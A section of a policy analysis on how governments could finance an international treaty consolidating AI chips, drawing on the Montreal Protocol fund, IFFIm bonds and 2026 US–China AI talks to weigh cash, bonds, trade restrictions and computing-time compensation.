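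The value of a note depends on how firmly it binds the government that issued it. In the United States, the 2025 law took back money that agencies had not yet legally committed. A note would be much harder to cancel if Congress had fully funded it and the government had formally handed it over, but it would be little better than a pledge if it depended on future votes in Congress. In the worst case, the United States would refuse to pay, leaving the $3 billion fund $660 million short and with no practical way to seize the money.

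### Bonds backed by long-term pledges

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) turns future donations into cash. Britain, France, Italy, Norway and other governments sign legally binding agreements to pay it fixed amounts, some over about twenty years. IFFIm sells bonds to investors and gives the proceeds to Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries. The donors' yearly payments then repay the investors. Its first bond raised $1 billion in November 2006.

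A chip fund could do the same, since most of its costs would come early and governments would rather pay slowly. The amount it could borrow depends on what the pledges are worth today. At 5% interest, a pledge of equal yearly payments for fifteen years is worth:

**Present value = yearly payment × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.05 = yearly payment × 10.38**

To reassure investors, the fund would borrow less than the full value of its pledges. If it limited its debt to 70% of that value, it would need pledges with a present value of $4.29 billion, or $413 million a year, to raise $3 billion. Repaying the bonds would take $289 million a year, or $4.34 billion over fifteen years, of which about $1.34 billion would be interest. The remaining $124 million a year would cover missed donor payments. If every donor kept paying, the fund could spend it on inspections or later claims.

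The cushion would protect investors against the loss of any donor that provided less than 30% of the money. If the United States paid 22% and stopped, the fund would still receive $322 million a year, more than the $289 million it needed. If the United States and China were the only donors, with shares of 52% and 48%, and the United States stopped paying, the fund would receive only $198 million a year and could not repay its bonds. Investors would anticipate this and charge much higher interest or refuse to lend. A fund led by two rivals is poorly suited to issuing bonds unless many other governments join or each rival promises to cover the other's share.

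A development bank can fund more with the same capital because its borrowers repay their loans. A chip owner would keep the fund's money, so only donors could repay any bonds the fund issued. IIED's *Putting pledges into practice* reports that some governments raised a related point about the Green Climate Fund. They argued that clever loan arrangements would shift costs onto recipients and that the fund simply needed more capital.

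Investors would also study the conditions attached to the pledges. IFFIm's donors can reduce their payments if vaccine-receiving countries fall into long arrears with the International Monetary Fund. Donors to a chip fund might want a similar right to stop paying if another country broke the treaty. If they used that right, the bonds would lose their backing after the fund had already spent the borrowed money.

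American budget law is another obstacle. Federal agencies generally can't commit money before Congress provides it, and the United States is not among IFFIm's donors. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in 2024 when it approved $7.1 billion over twenty years for three Pacific island countries without requiring a new vote each year. A chip fund would need that kind of law, because a pledge Congress had to renew annually would add little to what the fund could borrow.

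| Method | Cash for a $3 billion fund at the start | Main cost | If a donor with a 22% share stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid capital | All of it | Governments must find the whole sum before the treaty takes effect | The fund keeps what it already has |
| Promissory notes payable on demand | All of it, if every donor honors its notes | The fund earns no interest on uncashed notes | The fund loses up to $660 million |
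| Bonds | All of it, if investors buy them in time | About $1.3 billion in interest over fifteen years | The fund can still repay investors, but its cushion falls from $124 million to $33 million a year |

Bonds would take the longest to prepare. Britain proposed the idea behind IFFIm in 2003, more than three years before its first bond sale. For the first 120 days, a chip fund would do better with a deposit from each major party and promissory notes it could cash on demand. It could consider bonds later if governments decided to buy out more hardware than any single budget could cover.

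## Whether richer AI powers would pay for other countries' chips

A self-interested government will pay another country to join a treaty if that country's participation is worth more to it than the payment and can't be secured for less. Both conditions held for the ozone treaty in 1990. For chips, they probably hold for some poorer countries, but not between the United States and China.

### When a payment makes sense

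A hypothetical country's companies own 50,000 H100-equivalents. Joining the treaty would cost the country $700 million in moving expenses and lost computing, and the lower risk of an AI catastrophe would be worth $100 million to it. It would lose a net $600 million by joining, so it would stay out. If the United States and China would together gain $2 billion from its participation, any payment between $600 million and $2 billion would leave all three better off.

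Trade restrictions lower the price the members have to pay. Suppose the members refuse to sell new chips to countries outside the treaty, and that this ban costs the country $400 million and the members $50 million in lost sales.

| What happens | Invented country | United States and China together |
|---|---|---|
| It stays out, with no restrictions | $0 | $0 |
| It joins without payment | −$600 million | +$2 billion |
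| It joins for $700 million | +$100 million | +$1.3 billion |
| It stays out and loses access to new chips | −$400 million | −$50 million |
| It joins for $300 million to avoid the restrictions | −$300 million | +$1.7 billion |

The members now have to offer only slightly more than $200 million:

**Smallest payment = cost of joining − the country's own benefit − cost of being left out**

If being left out cost the country more than $600 million, it would join for nothing.

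Nobody can force a country to join a treaty, and a country may do best by staying out while others cooperate. The economist Scott Barrett therefore argues in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that a treaty has to be "self-enforcing", so that members gain more by staying than by leaving. But strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, he writes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008).

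In the example, carrying out the threat costs the members $50 million, so the country might doubt they would do it. A threat to withhold chips is more believable than most, because the United States already gives up sales to China through its export controls. It would be harder to make the threat legitimate, because the two countries whose companies own at least 85% of the world's AI computing capacity would be telling all the others to hand over control of their own capacity or go without chips. An offer of money would make that demand easier to defend.

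Paying countries to join also gives them a reason to wait for a better offer. Published rates with a closing date would discourage this. The payers may delay too. If the invented country's participation is worth $1 billion each to the United States and China, either would gain even by paying the whole $300 million, so each may wait for the other to pay. Fixing each payer's share in advance would discourage that.

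### The bargain in London

In 1990, developing countries had more than three-quarters of the world's people but used less than 16% of its ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (Gallagher, 1992). The worry was that their use would grow. Meadows (1990) pointed out in a column that May that India's use of CFCs was growing by 30% a year and that China planned to supply refrigerators to 200 million households.

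Neither China nor India had signed the Protocol. In 1989 both had warned that they would stay out unless developed countries paid much of their costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls* (1990). China estimated its costs at about $40 million for the first three years. India sought $1 billion for the fund, The Hindu reports, while Western governments offered $240 million for 1991 to 1993. One study had estimated India's own extra costs at $1 billion over twenty years.

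India also wanted the treaty to require rich countries to transfer the technology for making substitutes, which private Western companies controlled. It even argued that countries should be able to receive help before joining the treaty, which would have made the fund a much weaker incentive to join.

The United States first refused to provide any new money. At a meeting in Geneva in May 1990, its delegates argued that the World Bank already had enough. Meadows put the American share at only $15 million to $20 million a year, or about ten cents for each American. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated in 1988 that the Protocol would be worth about $3.6 trillion to the United States, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer, and that acting alone would be worth about $1.4 trillion. China and India accounted for only part of the difference, but even a small part would have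 been worth many times the payment.

Gallagher attributes Washington's refusal to pay to fear of setting a precedent for larger and more expensive problems, such as climate change, and this was probably its main concern. Other people objected to the principle of paying. Meadows accused developing countries of "environmental blackmail" but still thought the United States should pay, because the price was low and those countries needed the money.

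Allies including British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher urged President George H. W. Bush to change his mind, and in mid-June he did. Sununu (1990), in *Statement by Chief of Staff Sununu*, gave three criteria for supporting a fund:

- there was adequate scientific evidence of the problem's causes and effects
- there was strong evidence that the agreed steps would solve it
- the resources needed were "reasonable and predictable".

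The administration also wanted the World Bank to run the fund and the other parties to accept that the fund set no precedent. It got only part of this. The World Bank became one of several agencies working under a committee in which developing countries had half the votes. The amended Protocol's preamble describes the cost as predictable, which Gallagher reads as an attempt to keep the fund from becoming a model for climate change. Two years later, governments used very similar language about incremental costs in the UN climate convention.

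The final agreement tied the fund's size to which countries joined. The fund would start with $160 million for three years and could grow to $240 million if countries such as India and China joined. The United States would provide a quarter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). When China announced in June 1991 that it would join, the parties raised the total to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991). The American share of that increase was about $10 million.

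India joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. In a reply to the Rajya Sabha (1990), the upper house of India's parliament, Environment Minister Maneka Gandhi had said that India did not object to the compromise on phase-out dates. The wording on technology had been harder to settle. Rich countries eventually accepted a duty to ensure that technology was transferred, whereas under the original Protocol they only had to cooperate.

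### What the trade limits added

Members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and they planned to extend the ban to some products containing those chemicals. A country that stayed out could lose both its suppliers and its export customers. According to Barrett in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, by 1992 India could see its potential market shrinking and had been promised payments if it joined.

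It is difficult to say whether the fund or the trade restrictions mattered more. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) credits the fund with attracting China and the trade restrictions with bringing in reluctant states. But India and China faced both incentives at once, so their decisions don't show how much each one mattered. Gallagher warned that some of the restrictions on products would not take effect for years and that any member could opt out of them.

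The London talks had another advantage that a chip treaty would lack. They succeeded largely because practical substitutes for most of the chemicals were nearly available, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) explains that some American companies already held patents on the substitutes and wanted other countries to buy them. Meadows expected much of the fund's money to go straight to the American chemical company Du Pont. American companies would gain less from a fund that bought foreign chips and destroyed them.

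A chip fund would also struggle to meet the Bush administration's three criteria. Governments disagree about how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. Consolidation would prevent such a catastrophe only if inspectors could find hidden clusters and tell permitted work from prohibited training. Possible costs range from $3 billion for moving small clusters and securing large sites to more than $100 billion for buying out 30% of the world's chips. The small-cluster version comes closest to being "reasonable and predictable" in cost, because most of the expense would appear on movers' invoices.

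### The United States and China paying third countries

If chip owners worldwide lost $100 billion, those outside the United States and China would lose about $7 billion to $14 billion. The four largest American data-center builders plan to spend that much in a week or less. A single country's refusal to join could do serious harm, since one cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three hours. That country would also attract companies that wanted to train models the treaty banned. The best argument for paying even fairly small owners is that the damage a country could do doesn't shrink in proportion to its share of the world's chips, as it roughly does with CFCs.

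Much of the computing power in third countries may require little payment to the host. American companies own many of the large data centers abroad, and the US government could order them to comply. The host would need money only for its share of the inspections and perhaps for lost taxes and jobs.

The obvious alternative to paying for locally owned chips is an export ban. The MIRI draft would already deny AI chips to countries outside the treaty, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete within a few years, at no cost to the fund. If China joined the treaty, those countries couldn't buy replacements from Huawei either.

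An export ban works too slowly to stop a training run on chips the country already has. Smugglers can also get around it, as they have in bringing chips into China. Financial sanctions would hurt sooner, but a government that thought the treaty unfair might endure them for years. Trade limits are therefore more useful for reducing the payment needed to get countries to join than for replacing it.

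The method might be more practical for chips than for most climate policy. In *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, Barrett recommends separate agreements for individual sectors, with trade access for countries that accept their obligations. AI chips are a narrow sector with few designers and even fewer advanced factories, so customs officers would have relatively few suppliers to watch. The coalition would need the agreement of the governments that host those factories, especially Taiwan's.

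Paying wealthy foreign companies would be harder to justify. A Gulf sovereign fund can absorb a loss that would bankrupt a small Malaysian cloud company, so American or Chinese taxpayers would have reason to object to compensating the fund. The treaty could reserve cash for countries below the World Bank's high-income threshold. That would exclude the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which count as developing countries under the Montreal Protocol. Those governments would probably ask for access to advanced chips or a say in the treaty's rules instead.

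### The United States and China paying each other

The United States would gain more from China's participation than from any other country's. Chinese owners would bear perhaps $7 billion to $14 billion of a $100 billion worldwide loss, and covering that would be a small price for a treaty that American leaders believed would prevent a catastrophe. The United States has financed a rival before, when it paid to dismantle Russian weapons through the Nunn–Lugar program, although it found its conditions hard to enforce. It also provided about a quarter of the Multilateral Fund's money while the fund was paying Chinese factories to close.

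But the amounts were much smaller, and China, unlike Russia in 1992, can afford to compensate its own companies. Any dollar the United States gave those companies would free a dollar for the Chinese government to spend on its military or chip industry.

The two countries can also offer each other restraint instead of money. Suppose the treaty's limits would cost the United States $50 billion and China $20 billion, and each would gain $100 billion from the other's restraint. If both sign, the United States gains $50 billion and China gains $80 billion. Neither would accept the limits alone, but each can make its signature depend on the other's, so neither needs to be paid to sign.

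A payment might be necessary if one side had much more to lose. If the United States valued its lead in AI so highly that the limits would cost it $120 billion, it would lose $20 billion by signing. China would still gain $80 billion, so in theory it could pay the United States between $20 billion and $80 billion. The contribution formulas also tend to make China the net payer. But China's leaders would have to explain why they were sending billions to American technology companies after the US government had spent years trying to slow China's AI industry. They would also suspect that the United States had exaggerated the value of its lead to get a larger payment.

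Relaxing export controls would be a more plausible concession than cash. The United States could let China buy better chips for monitored facilities, which would help Chinese companies without sending them American tax money. But China could later expel the inspectors and keep the chips.

Richer AI powers don't seem close to formally discussing whether to pay for other countries' chips. Before the first official AI talks, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested leaving chip exports to separate meetings to improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

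### The dispute over China's status

Money for China is a sensitive subject in the US Congress. In September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs, by 69 votes to 27. Senators first voted 96 to 0 to add a declaration that China is not a developing country and that UN bodies should not treat it as one. They also instructed the secretary of state to propose removing China from the Montreal Protocol's list of developing countries.

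The declaration could not change the list by itself, because all the parties have to make that decision together. China still owes the Multilateral Fund nothing for 2027 to 2029, although it now pays 20% of the UN's regular budget. The rules provide some basis for its place on the list, since they classify countries by their past use of chemicals, not by wealth. China's average income was almost exactly the world average in the latest UN calculation, so it is much poorer per person than the United States but hardly a typical aid recipient.

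The vote is good evidence that neither party in the Senate wanted to defend treating China as a developing country. But most senators then approved Kigali, so the vote doesn't show that they would reject any treaty that benefits China. American manufacturers had lobbied for Kigali because they wanted to sell the next generation of chemicals and equipment. They also had a reason to want the United States to join because, from 2033, members are due to stop trading HFCs with countries that haven't joined. The same trade threat had helped to bring India into the Protocol.

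Support for the Montreal Protocol has been easier to sustain than support for its fund. By April 2026, Congress had halted American contributions to the Multilateral Fund, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*. A chip treaty that sent money to Chinese companies would start with much less political support.

China might object to being required to contribute. It spends heavily in other developing countries, and in 2024 it said it had provided or raised 177 billion yuan, about $24 billion, for their climate work since 2016. But it generally describes such support as voluntary cooperation and has resisted the formal obligations of a donor. It might readily finance a monitored data center in Pakistan but refuse an assessed contribution to a fund that could finance the same center.

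### What the new US–China dialogue covers

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to hold the next round by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's account describes discussions of AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

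These public accounts contain nothing about compensating chip owners, creating a fund or limiting either country's chips. In September, even the incident channel had no starting date, and the two countries had not agreed on which incidents to report or what information to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, before a third summit in Shenzhen. He expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The money he discussed concerned trade, where the two governments plan matching tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. If they negotiate over chips, equal concessions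 like these are more likely than a payment from one to the other.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to produce technological cooperation or broad rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that the September results might already be close to the most that current relations allowed, VOA reports. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep competing. A serious accident could quickly change both countries' calculations. For now, they are discussing how to warn each other of danger, which is a much smaller step than sharing the cost of removing it.

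### Each country paying only its own owners

The United States and China could each compensate their own companies, which would avoid the argument over subsidizing a rival. Each government could set rates that fit its own law and recover some of the money through taxes. In the United States, compensation might also help the treaty pass. Senate approval requires two-thirds of the members voting, so companies that expected to lose tens of billions of dollars could block the treaty by persuading just over a third of them. Paying these companies could be worth the expense for the same reason as paying a foreign government.

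But the expense would be hard to defend. If American owners lost $79 billion and the government covered all of it, it would cost about $230 per American, compared with ten cents a year for the ozone fund. Much of the money would go to some of the richest companies in the world, which might also recover part of the loss by charging higher rents for the chips that kept running.

Some people would argue that nobody deserves payment for giving up something that could cause a catastrophe. Governments often ban dangerous products without compensating their owners. In 2018, for example, the United States ordered owners of bump stocks, which make rifles fire faster, to destroy or surrender them without payment. The Supreme Court later overturned the ban because the agency that issued it had exceeded its authority. Australia, however, paid owners when it banned many rifles and shotguns after a mass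 shooting in 1996. It collected about 650,000 guns and funded the payments with a temporary tax.

A chip cluster is dangerous mainly because it could be used for large AI training runs. If the treaty bans those runs, an AI company has a weak claim to compensation for the profits it expected from them. A company that was running a weather model has a much stronger claim if it had to switch off its chips because inspectors couldn't confirm how the chips were being used.

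It may be worth paying even an undeserving owner to register chips that inspectors would otherwise miss, though this applies mostly to small owners.

If each government compensated only its own chip owners, owners in poorer countries would fare worst. Malaysia, for example, might have to choose between compensating a local cloud company and paying for schools, and it could decide not to join. Domestic compensation is probably best for the two AI powers, but they would still need to finance third countries that they could not persuade to join for less money.

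### Computing time instead of cash

The treaty's richer members could also compensate other countries with guaranteed time on monitored chips. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, group the ways to spread AI's gains to more countries into sharing resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and money. They suggest that leading AI countries could make these benefits depend on compliance with safety rules, which would give others a reason to join international agreements.

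Suppose a country gives up 10,000 H100s for destruction and receives the same amount of computing time in an American facility. At $2 an hour and 80% use, that time would be worth about $140 million a year. If supplying it cost 60% of the market price, the United States would spend $84 million a year. Buying the chips outright at the hypothetical price used earlier, $15,000 each, would cost $150 million, so providing access would be cheaper for only about 21 months. It would be better to move the country's chips into the facility and keep them running. The fund would then pay for transport, space and power, but not replacement computing.

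Access has some political advantages over cash. Much of the spending would go to companies in the countries that paid for it, as some of the ozone fund's money did. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials already see exports of American AI as a way to counter rivals' influence. Members could suspend access if a country broke the treaty, but would have trouble recovering cash. A rich Gulf state that had no use for a few hundred million dollars might still want a guaranteed supply of scarce computing power.

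Dennis and colleagues also identify problems with benefit sharing. It may be redundant if people can already buy the same services. A guarantee of computing time would be worth little while any customer could rent chips at the market price, but it would become valuable if the treaty made chips scarce. Sharing can also spread dangerous capabilities, though inspectors could limit this risk more easily if countries used chips in a monitored facility than if they received their own.

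Coercion is the most serious problem. A government that relied on an American data center for its hospitals and tax office would find it hard to oppose the United States on anything else. India feared similar technological dependence in 1990, and the promise of technology transfer it received was only partly kept. Seven years into the Multilateral Fund's work, Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* called technology transfer largely a "non-starter". Western governments had made the promise, but private companies held the technology and did not want to give up their monopolies.

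Cloud companies might behave the same way. If rents rose by 30%, the 10,000-chip guarantee would be worth about $182 million a year to its recipient, and the company supplying it could earn that much more by selling the computing time to another customer. The treaty should therefore make the government, not the company, responsible for delivering that time. A recipient could ask for half of its time in an American facility and half in a Chinese one, so that neither country could cut it off completely. Each provider could also deposit a year's rental value with the fund, which would pay it to the recipient if access stopped.
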